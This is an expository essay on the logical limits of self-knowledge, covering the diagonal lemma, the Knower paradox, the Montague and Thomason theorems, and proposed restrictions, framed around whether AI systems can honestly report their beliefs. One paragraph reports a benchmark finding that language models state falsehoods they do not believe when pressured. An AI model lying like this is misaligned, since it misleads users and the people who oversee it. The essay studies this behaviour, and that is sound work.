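# Logical limits on a system's knowledge and honest reporting of its own beliefs

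## How a system can have beliefs about its own beliefs

Introspective reasoners have beliefs about the world and beliefs about those beliefs. A person who thinks the shop is shut usually thinks that she thinks so, and can tell a friend. Logicians have known since the 1960s that this ability has limits. Once a reasoner can form sentences about everything it believes, some very natural rules for knowledge and belief contradict one another. These results matter for artificial intelligence because developers want systems to report what they believe, and a system that does so is making a claim about itself.

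A system that answers questions can be asked whether it believes the sentence "This system does not believe this sentence." If it does, the sentence is false, and the system has a false belief that it could catch just by checking what it believes. If it doesn't, the sentence is true, and the system is missing a truth about itself that a user can correctly believe. Answering "no" doesn't obviously solve the problem, because anyone who sincerely answers "no, I don't believe that" presumably believes that they don't believe it, which is what the sentence means.

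### Having a belief, getting it right, reporting it

To report its own beliefs correctly, a system must have an inner state that represents what it believes, that representation must be accurate, and the system must put it into words. A system can fail to meet any of these requirements. A spam filter sorts mail without representing its own sorting. A chatbot may have picked up a description of itself from its training text, and that description may be wrong. A system with an accurate view of its own beliefs may still tell the user something else.

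Having accurate beliefs about one's own beliefs is harder than it seems, because each new belief adds to the set being described. Perlis (1988), in *Languages with Self-Reference II*, gives an example that doesn't depend on a trick sentence. An agent has exactly two beliefs, A and B. It notices this and concludes "I have exactly two beliefs". Now it has three, so the new belief is false. If it had concluded "I have at least two beliefs" instead, the new belief would have been true. So some truths about a system stop being true when the system comes to believe them.

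Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, distinguish truthfulness, where the words fit the facts, from honesty, where the words fit the speaker's own beliefs. In their formal version, the system has its own model of the environment, separate from the true one. An answer is truthful if it matches the actual value of the thing in question, and honest if no other answer is more probable under the system's own model, given what it observes. Answering "yes" to a yes-or-no question at 51 percent confidence therefore counts as honest. Their running example is a weather reporter. If its wind gauge has jammed at zero and nobody has told it, "no wind" is an honest but untrue answer on a stormy day.

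Friedl and colleagues also prove that in suitable environments a capable enough agent with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful. That theorem covers questions about the environment. When the question is about the system's own beliefs, such as "do you believe it is windy?", the truthful answer matches what the system believes about the wind, while the honest answer matches what it believes about that belief. A system that is wrong about its own beliefs can therefore misreport them and still be honest.

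*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) asked language models factual questions neutrally, then again under pressure to give a false answer, and counted a lie when the pressured statement contradicted the neutral one. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation gave correct neutral answers more often (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). Those models are now old, and the automatic grading agreed with human labels only 86 percent of the time. Still, correlations of opposite sign are hard to reconcile with the idea that honesty and accuracy are the same quality.

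### Operators and predicates

Logicians have two formal notations for "the system believes that...". A belief operator attaches directly to a sentence, as "not" does, so it turns "it is raining" into "the system believes that it is raining". A belief predicate, written B(x), attaches to a name, as "is tall" does, but the name refers to a sentence. Halbach, Leitgeb and Welch, in *Possible-Worlds Semantics for Modal Notions Conceived as Predicates*, explain that grammatically an operator takes a formula, while a predicate takes a term.

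This sounds like bookkeeping until one tries to generalise. "Everything I told you, I believe" becomes, with a predicate,

∀x (Told(x) → B(x)).

If we treat "believes that" as an operator, we cannot use it to state the general claim "For every x, if I told you x, then I believe x." The variable x stands where a name would stand, and "believes that" needs a whole sentence after it. We could write out the claim separately for each statement, but the list would never end.

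Designers of AI systems want to express general claims about a system's beliefs, using variables that range over sentences. One of Bolander's examples, in *From Logic Programming Semantics to the Consistency of Syntactical Treatments of Knowledge*, is a user who believes that the system only utters what it believes. This describes honesty as a general property of the system, so it covers even sentences nobody has thought of yet. Perlis wants a reasoner to be able to believe that it has a false belief somewhere, which also needs a variable, as in "there is an x such that I believe x and x is not true." Any sensible machine should be able to consider that possibility, but believing it can produce a paradox. If the machine believes it and all its other beliefs are true, then this belief is true if and only if it is false.

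Operators in their ordinary form avoid the inconsistency, but they are less expressive, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) notes. Perlis shows that operator logics become just as prone to inconsistency once they can also describe substituting one expression for another. So operators seem to be safe because they can express so little, not because they embody a better theory of belief. Halbach (2020), in *Modal Predicates*, argues that notions of this kind should be predicates anyway, because operators can't express enough.

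### Building a sentence about itself

A predicate applies to names, so every sentence needs a name. In English, we can name a sentence by putting it in quotation marks. In a formal language, we usually give each symbol a number and combine those numbers into a single code for the whole string. With two digits per letter (a = 01, b = 02 and so on), "rain" becomes 18010914. Any coding works if we can convert mechanically in both directions. If ⌜p⌝ is the code of the sentence p, then "the system believes p" is written B(⌜p⌝). Operations on sentences become arithmetic functions on their codes. One function takes the code of any sentence to the code of its negation, and another carries out substitution.

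One might hope to block the opening example by banning the words "this sentence". It doesn't help. Any phrase can follow its own quotation:

> "has three words" has three words.

That one is true and harmless. Now do the same with a longer phrase:

> "forms, after its own quotation, a sentence that the system does not believe" forms, after its own quotation, a sentence that the system does not believe.

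The displayed sentence is about whatever results from writing the quoted phrase after its own quotation. That result is the displayed sentence itself, letter for letter. So the sentence refers to itself without using the words "this sentence", and it is true exactly when the system does not believe it. In *The diagonal lemma as the formalized Grelling paradox*, Serény derives the formal proof from an English sentence of almost this shape, partly to dispel what the logician Vann McGee called the proof's "rabbit-out-of-a-hat quality".

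In arithmetic, substitution replaces quotation. Let sub(n, m) be the code of the sentence you get by taking the formula with code n and writing the number m in place of its variable. Then:

1. Let C(x) be the formula ¬B(sub(x, x)). It means: the system does not believe the sentence you get by putting the number x into the formula with code x.
2. C(x) is a formula like any other, so it has a code. Call it k.
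3. Put k into C(x), and call the result D. So D is ¬B(sub(k, k)).
4. Now work out sub(k, k). It is the code of what you get by putting k into the formula with code k. That formula is C(x), and putting k into it gives D.

So D holds if and only if ¬B(⌜D⌝), which makes D a diagonal sentence for "the system does not believe x". D contains the code of the shorter formula C(x) and a recipe for computing D's own code from it. It therefore doesn't have to contain its own code, which would make it longer than itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* gives the same construction with substitution as a relation, because the plain language of arithmetic has no symbol for the substitution function.

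Nothing in those steps depended on belief. The diagonal lemma, which *Tarski's Undefinability Theorem and Diagonal Lemma* (2020) credits to Kurt Gödel and Rudolf Carnap, is the general statement: for every formula A(x) with one free variable there is a sentence D such that the theory proves

D ↔ A(⌜D⌝).

A very weak theory is enough, such as Robinson arithmetic, which has seven axioms about zero, "the next number", addition and multiplication, and lacks the principle of mathematical induction. B can be a new symbol about which the theory assumes nothing. The construction requires little more than the ability to edit strings of text, which Perlis considers a minimum for any reasoner that handles language.

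The lemma shows that D and A(⌜D⌝) are provably equivalent, so they have the same truth value, but it does not show that they have the same meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* therefore warns that the common description of D as a sentence that talks about itself suggests too much. The equivalence is still enough to derive contradictions.

### Principles of knowledge and belief

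The diagonal sentence causes problems only when combined with assumptions about how knowledge or belief behaves. The usual assumptions follow, with K(x) standing for knowledge and a shopper named Ann as the example.

| Principle | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factivity | K(⌜p⌝) → p | If Ann knows that the shop is shut, it is shut. |
| Closure | B(⌜p → q⌝) → (B(⌜p⌝) → B(⌜q⌝)) | Ann believes that it is Sunday, and that if it is Sunday the shop is shut. So she believes that the shop is shut. |
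| Positive introspection | B(⌜p⌝) → B(⌜B(⌜p⌝)⌝) | Ann believes that the shop is shut, and believes that she believes it. |
| Consistency | ¬B(⌜p ∧ ¬p⌝) | Ann does not believe that the shop is both shut and not shut. |
| Self-trust | B(⌜B(⌜p⌝) → p⌝) | Ann believes that if she believes the shop is shut, then it is shut. |

Logicians usually also assume that the reasoner believes (or knows) whatever basic arithmetic proves, so the reasoner believes the equivalence between D and ¬B(⌜D⌝).

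Factivity separates knowledge from belief. If the shop turns out to be open, Ann never knew it was shut; she only believed it was. Closure applies to knowledge as well as belief, and it is an idealisation, since nobody believes every consequence of their beliefs. Positive introspection is easy to accept for a belief someone has just voiced, but much harder to accept for one that shows only in their behaviour.

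Self-trust is a reasoner's belief that if she believes something, it is true. Asserted about Ann from outside, that conditional would be factivity for belief, which is absurd for anyone fallible. To Ann it can look almost empty, because once she believes p, she also accepts "if I believe p, then p". It has content for sentences she has not settled, where she vouches in advance for a conclusion she hasn't reached. Löb's theorem, a result about provability, makes this advance guarantee a serious problem. A forward-looking version of self-trust covers whatever one will come to believe tomorrow. Self-trust is also in tension with Perlis's wish for a machine that can suspect itself of error.

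Bolander groups factivity, closure, belief in arithmetic and the knowledge version of self-trust as principles of knowledge. For belief, he drops factivity and adds positive introspection and consistency. Both sets look reasonable, but each is inconsistent with arithmetic when it applies to every sentence of the language. The Knower paradox shows this for knowledge, and a closely related paradox shows it for belief.

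### What "belief" could mean for a language model

All this assumes there is a fact about which sentences the system believes. For a language model, a program that predicts and produces text, researchers have at least three candidates for what that fact is.

Ren and colleagues define a model's belief as the answer it gives when nothing pushes it to deceive, provided that the answer stays consistent across related questions. They ask three times, add two indirect questions when the matter is yes-or-no, and record "no belief" if the replies conflict. This test is easy to run and works on any model, but it can't distinguish a belief from an answer the model has been trained to repeat.

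In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) look for a representation in a model's activations that marks sentences as true or false. They look inside the model because its behaviour gives little evidence of belief. Offering it a bet, for example, reveals little, since it can't collect the money and may have no preference for winning. The representation should be accurate, coherent and uniform across subjects, and the model should use it in producing its output. All four criteria come in degrees.

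That last worry is somewhat weaker now. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat belief as a disposition to act, and their questions include bets. They asked a model 16 differently framed questions about each of 500 cases in each of three areas (screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments), then tried to explain all of its responses to a case by one hidden number between 0 and 1. This worked well for the most capable models and much less well for weaker ones. For the most capable models, a number inferred from the model's probability judgments predicted its decisions, and the reverse, ranking cases correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time. But all of the questions were about facts outside the model, so the results don't yet show that there is an equally definite fact about what a model believes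 about its own beliefs.

Whether the sentence at the start is true depends on which of these accounts we use. By Ren and colleagues' rule, a model that wavers over the sentence doesn't believe it, so the sentence is true. But a probe (a small program trained to read beliefs from the model's activations) might find that the same model internally represents the sentence as true. On that account, the model believes the sentence, so the sentence is false. On Smolin and Wilder's account, the model believes the sentence to some degree, and the sentence has no truth value until someone decides how high a degree counts as believing.

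## The Knower paradox and its versions for belief

The Knower paradox grew out of a puzzle about school tests. A class meets on Monday, Wednesday and Friday, and the teacher announces a surprise test for next week, meaning a test whose day the students can't know beforehand. Teachers do give surprise tests, but a student argues that this is impossible. The test can't be on Friday, because by Thursday everyone would know that only Friday remained. With Friday ruled out, the class could predict a Wednesday test on Tuesday, and the same reasoning then rules out Monday.

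The philosophers David Kaplan and Richard Montague took up the puzzle in 1960. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* explains, they rewrote the announcement so that it refers to itself. Either the test is on Monday and you don't know this before Monday, or it is on Wednesday and you don't know this before Wednesday, or likewise for Friday, or you know that this announcement is false. They then noticed that the number of days doesn't matter. One can take days away until none remain, and the announcement shrinks to its last clause:

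> Someone knows that this sentence is false.

Suppose the sentence "Someone knows that this sentence is false" is true. Then someone knows that it is false, and since only truths can be known, it is false. This contradicts the supposition, so the sentence is false. But we have just proved that, so we know that it is false. This is what the sentence means, so it is true.

Medieval logicians knew puzzles of this kind. Thomas Bradwardine, writing in Oxford in the 1320s, discussed a sentence that amounts to "You do not know this sentence". Kaplan and Montague added an exact list of the assumptions needed to derive the contradiction.

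### The derivation

Let D be the sentence above. The diagonal lemma supplies a formal version of it, for which arithmetic proves D ↔ K(⌜¬D⌝). The derivation below follows de Vos, Verbrugge and Kooi (2023), in *Solutions to the Knower Paradox in the Light of Haack’s Criteria*, with Ann as the knower. It also uses I(⌜p⌝, ⌜q⌝), which means that one can derive q from p. The derivation makes three assumptions.

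- **E1:** K(⌜¬D⌝) → ¬D. If Ann knows that D is false, then D is false.
- **E2:** K(⌜E1⌝). Ann knows E1.
- **E3:** (I(⌜E1⌝, ⌜¬D⌝) ∧ K(⌜E1⌝)) → K(⌜¬D⌝). If ¬D follows from E1, and Ann knows E1, then she knows ¬D.

| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | D ↔ K(⌜¬D⌝) | Diagonal lemma |
| 2 | D → K(⌜¬D⌝) | Left-to-right half of line 1 |
| 3 | K(⌜¬D⌝) → ¬D | E1 (factivity) |
| 4 | D → ¬D | Lines 2 and 3 |
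| 5 | ¬D | Line 4: a sentence that implies its own negation is false |
| 6 | I(⌜E1⌝, ⌜¬D⌝) | Lines 1 to 5 derive ¬D from E1 |
| 7 | K(⌜E1⌝) | E2 (knowledge of factivity) |
| 8 | K(⌜¬D⌝) | Lines 6 and 7 with E3 (closure) |
| 9 | D | Line 8 and the right-to-left half of line 1 |
| 10 | D ∧ ¬D | Lines 5 and 9 |

At line 5, D is just a false sentence, like "Ann knows that two and two make five", and nothing is wrong yet. The problem arises when we let Ann follow the same proof, because as soon as she knows its result, that result is false.

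The assumptions are modest. E1 is a single instance of factivity. E2 requires Ann to have noticed that knowledge requires truth, at least in this case. E3 is a weak form of closure. People who reject closure often do so because small risks of error add up. For example, an author can have good grounds for each claim in a long book and still expect a mistake somewhere. Jerzak (2017) points out in *Non-Classical Knowledge* that this worry doesn't apply to a principle like E3, which lets Ann draw conclusions from only one premise at a time.

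### A shorter version, and Montague's theorem

Later writers often misplaced the negation, writing "does not know that" instead of "knows that not". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this mistake produced a cleaner paradox, based on the sentence "Nobody knows this sentence", or formally G ↔ ¬K(⌜G⌝).

1. K(⌜G⌝) → G, by factivity.
2. G → ¬K(⌜G⌝), by the diagonal lemma.
3. So K(⌜G⌝) → ¬K(⌜G⌝), and therefore ¬K(⌜G⌝).
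4. So G, by the diagonal lemma again.
5. Lines 1 to 4 prove G, so K(⌜G⌝), which contradicts line 3.

The last line uses necessitation, the rule that the knower knows whatever the theory proves. Schwarz, in *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox*, illustrates the difficulty with an ordinary competent person. The proof of G uses only arithmetic and one instance of factivity. Someone who knows both ought to be able to read the proof and come to know G. But the same premises prove that nobody knows G. The argument doesn't assume that the person is a machine, or that she can tell which sentences she knows.

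A sceptic who thinks that nobody knows anything can easily answer D by saying it is false. But this view makes G harder to handle, because G is then true and we have proved it. So the sceptic also has to deny that proving something is enough for knowing it. People do sometimes prove things without knowing them. A student may guess correctly that a step is valid, and the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer came to distrust his own most famous theorem. But the paradox needs only one person who follows the five short lines of the proof and understands them.

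A reader's comment on Schwarz's post suggests another way out: we may not know G because no human can hold the thought it expresses. Written out in full, G is perhaps a dozen lines of symbols, and it is longer still in pure arithmetic. The commenter concedes that this doesn't help with a cleverer being who could grasp G.

In 1963 Montague turned the short argument into a general theorem. Petzolt (2008), in *A Paradox Remains*, gives it in three lines. A theory is inconsistent if it contains

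- Robinson arithmetic;
- factivity, K(⌜p⌝) → p, for every sentence p;
- necessitation: from p, derive K(⌜p⌝).

K can also stand for necessity. "It is necessary that" seems to obey both rules, so Montague's theorem rules out a predicate for it too.

Bolander's list for knowledge replaces necessitation with three axioms: knowledge of factivity, closure and knowledge of arithmetic. The list is longer because necessitation is a strong assumption. Once factivity is an axiom of the theory, necessitation makes Ann know factivity too. In Bolander's version she knows only arithmetic by default, so her knowledge of factivity needs its own axiom. Ann still comes to know G. Arithmetic proves that if K(⌜G⌝) → G holds, then G holds. Ann knows this, and she knows K(⌜G⌝) → G, so by closure she knows G. By factivity G is true, so she doesn't know it, which is a contradiction.

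Researchers in artificial intelligence encountered this problem early. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, listed Kaplan and Montague's assumptions as three desirable but jointly inconsistent axioms in a 1981 note, *axiomatizing knowledge using consistency*.

### Thomason's theorem

In 1980 the logician Richmond Thomason proved a similar result for belief, which lacks factivity, so factivity cannot be the whole explanation. He assumed that Ann believes whatever can be proved in arithmetic or logic, and that her beliefs satisfy closure, self-trust and positive introspection.

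As Perlis states it, the conclusion is that Ann believes every sentence. Bolander also lists the axiom that her beliefs are consistent, which makes the theory that describes her inconsistent too.

The proof uses the belief version of D, "Ann believes that this sentence is false", so that arithmetic proves D ↔ B(⌜¬D⌝).

1. **B(⌜D ↔ B(⌜¬D⌝)⌝).** Ann believes what arithmetic proves, so she believes that D is true if and only if she believes ¬D.
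2. **B(⌜B(⌜¬D⌝) → ¬D⌝).** By self-trust, she believes that if she believes ¬D, she is right.
3. **B(⌜¬D⌝).** She can now reason: "Suppose D were true. Then I would believe ¬D. But if I believe ¬D, then ¬D. So D can't be true." By closure she believes the result.
4. **B(⌜B(⌜¬D⌝)⌝).** By positive introspection, she notices that she believes ¬D.
5. **B(⌜D⌝).** By line 1 she thinks that her believing ¬D is just what would make D true. So, by closure, she believes D.
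6. **B(⌜D ∧ ¬D⌝).** She believes both, and by closure she believes the contradiction. Since everything follows from a contradiction in ordinary logic, she believes everything.

No line requires any of Ann's beliefs to be true, and an outsider can work out which of them are false. Ann believes ¬D (line 3), so D is true and her belief is false. The conditional in line 2 is also false, because she believes ¬D and ¬D is false. Her self-trust is mistaken about this sentence, and the rest follows from her reasoning correctly.

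This makes the result for belief different in kind from the one for knowledge. Montague's theorem shows that no one could know in the way his axioms describe. Thomason's four assumptions, without the axiom that Ann is consistent, are satisfied by a reasoner that believes everything. Such a reasoner is possible but useless, since its beliefs give no information. Ann is an ideal reasoner, but Charles Cross later proved a related theorem for less idealised belief.

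### Knowing what one does not believe

Self-trust might look like the obvious culprit. But in 2017 Oxford University Press' *Two paradoxes of belief*, a post on the publisher's blog, set out two paradoxes that do without it. They use belief in an idealised sense in which Ann believes whatever her beliefs commit her to. This makes closure and necessitation plausible. The other ingredient concerns only her beliefs about what she does not believe, and it comes in two forms:

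- **Accurate denial:** B(⌜¬B(⌜p⌝)⌝) → ¬B(⌜p⌝). If Ann believes that she doesn't believe p, then she doesn't.
- **Negative introspection:** ¬B(⌜p⌝) → B(⌜¬B(⌜p⌝)⌝). If Ann doesn't believe p, then she believes that she doesn't.

Either one leads to a contradiction. The sentence S is "Ann does not believe this sentence", or S ↔ ¬B(⌜S⌝). It is closely related to Jean Buridan's medieval example "You do not believe this sentence" and to "I do not believe this sentence is true", which causes problems for theories of how to choose beliefs rationally. Ann believes the equivalence, so by closure she believes S if and only if she believes that she doesn't believe S. We will call this fact the link.

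Assume accurate denial, and suppose that Ann believes S. By the link, she believes that she doesn't believe S, so by accurate denial she doesn't believe S. This contradicts the supposition, so Ann doesn't believe S. Because we have proved this, Ann believes that she doesn't believe S, by necessitation. By the link, she then believes S, which contradicts what we proved.

If Ann doesn't believe S, then by negative introspection she believes that she doesn't, and by the link she believes S. This is a contradiction, so she does believe S, and by necessitation she believes that she believes it. But by the link she also believes that she doesn't believe it, so her beliefs are inconsistent. The Oxford University Press text leaves this second proof to the reader, with the hint that it needs the assumption of consistency.

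The post concludes that, as a matter of logic, nobody can have perfectly reliable beliefs about what they don't believe, but its first proof needs a further assumption. It applies necessitation to a result that already depends on accurate denial, so Ann has to *believe* that her denials are accurate. If they are accurate but she has no view on whether they are, the proof shows only that she doesn't believe S. Suppose a reasoner believes exactly what Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers, proves. If that theory is consistent, then by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it never proves of any sentence that it can't prove it. So the reasoner never denies believing anything, and therefore makes no false denials. Negative introspection is also possible by itself. A reasoner that wrongly believes it has no beliefs will deny believing each sentence, including all those it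 really doesn't believe.

No reasoner can have both accurate denial and negative introspection, though, if it believes the equivalence for S and satisfies closure. Together, the two properties mean that Ann believes that she doesn't believe S exactly when she doesn't believe it. By the link, she then believes S exactly when she doesn't believe S, which is a contradiction. A system that meets these conditions can avoid making false denials or avoid missing true ones, but it can't do both for every sentence. The argument doesn't use necessitation or assume anything about what Ann thinks of her own reliability.

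The blog post ends with the question of whether positive introspection, which is about the beliefs one does have, causes the same trouble. It does. Ghari (2014), in *A Note on Fixed Points in Justification Logics and the Surprise*, takes from the philosopher Paul Égré the theorem that closure, necessitation, consistency and positive introspection are jointly inconsistent. The proof uses the sentence S. If Ann believes S, then she believes that she believes it, and by the link she believes that she doesn't, which violates consistency. So she doesn't believe S. By necessitation she believes that she doesn't, and by the link she believes S. The theorem doesn't assume self-trust, but necessitation supplies something weaker, Ann's belief that her own beliefs are consistent.

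### Is this just the liar?

All of these sentences resemble the liar, "This sentence is false". Alfred Tarski proved that no language containing arithmetic can consistently have a predicate T with T(⌜p⌝) ↔ p for all of its own sentences. Factivity is the left-to-right half of that schema with K in place of T. Jerzak adds that knowledge of factivity and closure together play roughly the role of the other half, since they let us move from G to "Ann knows G". He concludes that the liar and the Knower have a common root and should have a common solution. Ghari points out that a truth predicate that obeys Tarski's schema is factive and obeys necessitation, so Montague's theorem already covers it, and Tarski's theorem is a special case of Montague's. *Possible Worlds Semantics and the Liar* likewise describes the results of Montague and of Kaplan and Montague as generalisations of Tarski's.

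Another comment on Schwarz's post, from April 2026, goes further. Suppose that knowing something means that it is true and that some further condition holds, such as having good reasons. The further condition can be replaced with anything, say "the sky is blue". The new predicate, "is true, and the sky is blue", is still factive, so the short argument still proves its version of G and proves that G lacks the new property. But G is true, because we have just proved it, so the other condition must fail, and we have proved that the sky is not blue. Since this absurd argument doesn't involve knowledge, it looks as though the paradox comes from the truth condition in "knows". One could resist by denying that proving G entitles us to call G true, which is a disputed move in theories of truth. Schwarz largely accepts the point about knowledge, and says that he is interested in the belief paradoxes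 partly because they may not depend on the liar in this way.

Thomason's proof partly supports him, because it uses neither a truth predicate nor factivity. A defender of the liar diagnosis can reply that self-trust is factivity as a principle Ann believes, just as someone with a naive theory of truth accepts "if p is true, then p". The paradoxes about disbelief use even smaller parts of Tarski's schema. Accurate denial is its left-to-right half and negative introspection is its right-to-left half, both limited to sentences about what Ann doesn't believe.

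The paradoxes do resemble one another, but solving the liar doesn't necessarily solve the rest. Weakening the rules for "true" does not by itself change any assumption in Thomason's proof, which never uses the word. A philosopher who weakens them still has to decide whether Ann may trust herself and whether Ann always notices what she believes. A remedy that changes the logic or restricts self-reference could deal with all the paradoxes together, which is why de Vos and colleagues hold that whether the liar and the Knower count as closely related may depend on the proposed solution.

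### What could give way

In most of these results, there are several principles one could reject, so consistency alone is a poor guide to choosing among them. De Vos and colleagues use three tests from the philosopher Susan Haack. A solution should provide a consistent theory, give a reason for rejecting the principle other than that it leads to paradox, and block the related paradoxes without blocking reasoning that we want to keep.

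By the second test, factivity is safe, and Jerzak reports that nobody seriously considers giving it up. The dispute about the Knower has been over whether to give up closure, which Maitzen rejected in 1998, or knowledge of factivity, which Cross preferred to give up in 2001. Real people often fail to draw conclusions because they run out of time and memory, but it is hard to see why that should limit knowledge itself. The assumptions about belief are easier to attack on independent grounds. People are often wrong about themselves, which counts against self-trust and accurate denial. They also have beliefs they have never noticed, which counts against positive introspection.

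The table shows what each result uses besides the diagonal lemma, and which principles one could drop or weaken to avoid it.

| Result | Principles used | Candidates for dropping |
|---|---|---|
| Knower (Kaplan and Montague, 1960) | Factivity, knowledge of factivity, closure under derivation | Knowledge of factivity, or closure |
| Montague (1963) | Factivity, necessitation | Necessitation, at least for results that depend on factivity |
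| Thomason (1980) | Belief in arithmetic and logic, closure, self-trust, positive introspection, consistency | Self-trust, positive introspection or closure; dropping only consistency leaves a reasoner that believes everything |
| First disbelief paradox (2017) | Closure, necessitation, accurate denial | Accurate denial, or the reasoner's belief in it |
| Second disbelief paradox (2017) | Closure, necessitation, consistency, negative introspection | Negative introspection, or the reasoner's belief in it |
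| Accurate denial and negative introspection together | Belief in arithmetic and logic, closure, both principles about disbelief | Either principle about disbelief, or closure |
| Positive introspection (Égré's theorem) | Closure, necessitation, consistency, positive introspection | Positive introspection, or the reasoner's belief in its own consistency |

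## First response: restrict what a system can say about itself

Each contradiction comes from applying a principle to an unusual sentence. Thomason's proof, for example, uses Ann's self-trust only once, for the negation of the diagonal sentence. She can believe without contradiction that if she believes the shop is shut, then it is shut. So one response is to keep the principles but not apply them to unusual sentences. Similarly, mathematicians keep division but exclude division by zero because it leads to contradictions.

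The case for this response is strong. Someone who gives up closure because of the Knower also gives it up for ordinary reasoning about shops and Sundays, whereas a restriction is meant to exclude only sentences that hardly anyone needs. The restriction also leaves two-valued logic unchanged. Bolander (2003), in *Logical Theories for Agent Introspection*, calls the Knower sentence pathological because it describes nothing except whether someone knows it. This is a reason to exclude the sentence that doesn't depend on the paradox, as Haack's second test requires. It is hard to decide which sentences to restrict, because some that people do need get excluded too.

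### Levels of truth and knowledge

Tarski responded to the liar paradox by dividing language into levels. Level 0 has no word for truth. Level 1 adds "true₀", which applies only to sentences of level 0. Level 2 adds "true₁", which applies only to sentences of levels 0 and 1, and so on. A liar sentence would have to deny its own truth using "trueₙ" for some n, but any sentence containing "trueₙ" is above level n, so "trueₙ" doesn't apply to it.

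In 1983 the philosopher C. Anthony Anderson proposed levels of knowledge. *Three Solutions to the Knower Paradox* (Poggiolesi, 2008) traces the idea to Gödel's theorem. Suppose Ann has a stock of known truths that includes arithmetic, and call knowledge at this stage K₀. Gödel's method produces a true sentence that does not follow from the stock. Ann can discover that it is true by reflecting that everything in her stock is true. Anderson assigns this new knowledge to a second stage, K₁.

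Factivity and closure hold at every level. But Ann knows that a given level is factive only at the next level up:

Kₙ₊₁(⌜Kₙ(⌜p⌝) → p⌝).

To see how this blocks the Knower, let D₀ be the Knower sentence for level 0, so that D₀ ↔ K₀(⌜¬D₀⌝).

1. K₀(⌜¬D₀⌝) → ¬D₀, by factivity at level 0.
2. So ¬D₀, because D₀ would imply its own negation.
3. Ann knows line 1, but only at level 1.
4. By closure at level 1, she knows ¬D₀ at level 1: K₁(⌜¬D₀⌝).

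The original derivation then concluded that D is true, because Ann knew ¬D. Here that step would need K₀(⌜¬D₀⌝), but line 4 gives only K₁(⌜¬D₀⌝). So D₀ is just false, and Ann knows this at level 1 but not at level 0. We can form a new sentence D₁ about level 1, but Ann knows only at level 2 that D₁ is false, and so on.

Anderson's language, unlike Tarski's, contains the troublesome sentence. K₀ may apply to sentences that contain K₀, and the contradiction doesn't arise because there is something Ann doesn't know about her own level. So his proposal restricts both her language and her trust in herself.

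Poggiolesi objects that Anderson changes the meaning of "know" between stages. At the first stage, Ann knows what she can derive in a fixed formal system. At the second, she knows something by reflecting informally on that system, which is a different kind of proof. A defender could answer that each new level is a formal theory with its own axioms, so nothing informal remains once someone has written the levels down. But Poggiolesi also points out that ordinary language has one word for knowledge, not an infinite series.

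Levels also make it impossible to generalise about all of one's knowledge or beliefs. Grim (1988), in *Truth, Omniscience, and the Knower*, notes that even "every proposition is either true or false" cannot, at any level, cover every proposition. "The system believes everything it says" has the same problem, because "believes" needs a subscript, so the claim covers only one level of belief. Introducing "knows at some level" doesn't help, because the sentence "Nobody knows this sentence at any level" then brings back the shorter version of the Knower.

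Speakers who talk about each other cause further difficulty. If Ann says that everything Bob says is false, and Bob says the same of Ann, each statement needs a higher level than the other.

### Retreating to operators

Going back to operators is a simpler way to exclude the paradoxical sentences. Montague took his theorem as a reason to treat necessity as an operator, and Grim recounts in *Operators in the Paradox of the Knower* that this became the standard view.

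Operators still allow a good deal of introspection. One of Bolander's examples is a robot that moves blocks. Someone adds a striped block to the table and asks the robot to put it on top of another. The robot has no information about the striped block, and it should notice this and ask. With K as an operator, it can represent the fact that it doesn't know the striped block to be on the white one:

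K¬K On(striped, white).

This sentence is about a shorter one, "I don't know that the striped block is on the white block", which is about a still shorter one, "The striped block is on the white block". That last sentence is about blocks. An operator sentence is always about a shorter sentence contained in it, so it can't be about itself.

This safety makes it harder for the robot to generalise. To represent "I know nothing about the striped block" with an operator, it has to go through the possible relations between blocks and deny knowledge of each. With a predicate, it could represent this as "there is no sentence about the striped block that I know".

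### Regular sentences

In 1988 Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque found a way to keep the predicate and gain the safety of operators. Their language contains every sentence that a belief predicate makes possible, including the diagonal sentence. They restrict the principles instead, applying them only to what are now called regular sentences. In Bolander's version, the regular formulas are the ones that three rules produce:

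1. Any basic formula without the belief predicate is regular, such as "the train leaves at nine".
2. Joining regular formulas with "and", or putting "not" or "there is an x such that" in front of one, gives a regular formula.
3. If p is regular, then B(⌜p⌝) is regular.

A regular sentence is a regular formula with no free variables. "There is a number that the system believes to be Mike's telephone number" is regular, because the variable stands for a telephone number inside a quoted sentence. B(x) is not regular, because the variable stands for the whole sentence. The diagonal sentence D, ¬B(sub(k, k)), is not regular either, because it applies B to an expression for computing a sentence's code rather than to the quotation of a regular sentence.

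Des Rivières and Levesque proved that arithmetic remains consistent when one adds either the principles of knowledge or the principles of belief for all regular sentences. Montague's and Thomason's full lists therefore cause no contradiction when restricted to these sentences. The original proof translated the regular sentences into a logic with operators.

### Why dependence has to bottom out

Bolander gives another proof, which explains why the regular sentences are safe. It uses logic programming, in which a program is a list of rules of the form "this holds if those hold". He writes rules for all the sentences of the language:

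- "p and q" holds if p holds and q holds.
- "Not p" holds if p does not hold.
- "Something is F" holds if "t is F" holds for some name t.
- "The system believes p" holds if p holds. This rule exists only when p is in the safe set.

Suppose we draw an arrow from each sentence to the sentences that its rule mentions. The first three rules lead to structurally simpler sentences, so an infinite path from a regular sentence would have to use the belief rule infinitely often. But each use of that rule removes one layer of "believes", and no rule adds a layer in regular sentences. Since a sentence has only finitely many layers, every path ends at a basic sentence, such as "the train leaves at nine". The facts determine whether basic sentences are true, and the truth values of the other sentences follow from theirs.

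If B(x) were allowed, this argument would fail. "The system believes something" has arrows to "the system believes q" for every sentence q, however many layers q has. If we added D to the safe set, D would have an arrow to "the system believes D", which would have an arrow back to D. Each trip around this loop would pass through a "not", so it would reverse whichever truth value we gave D.

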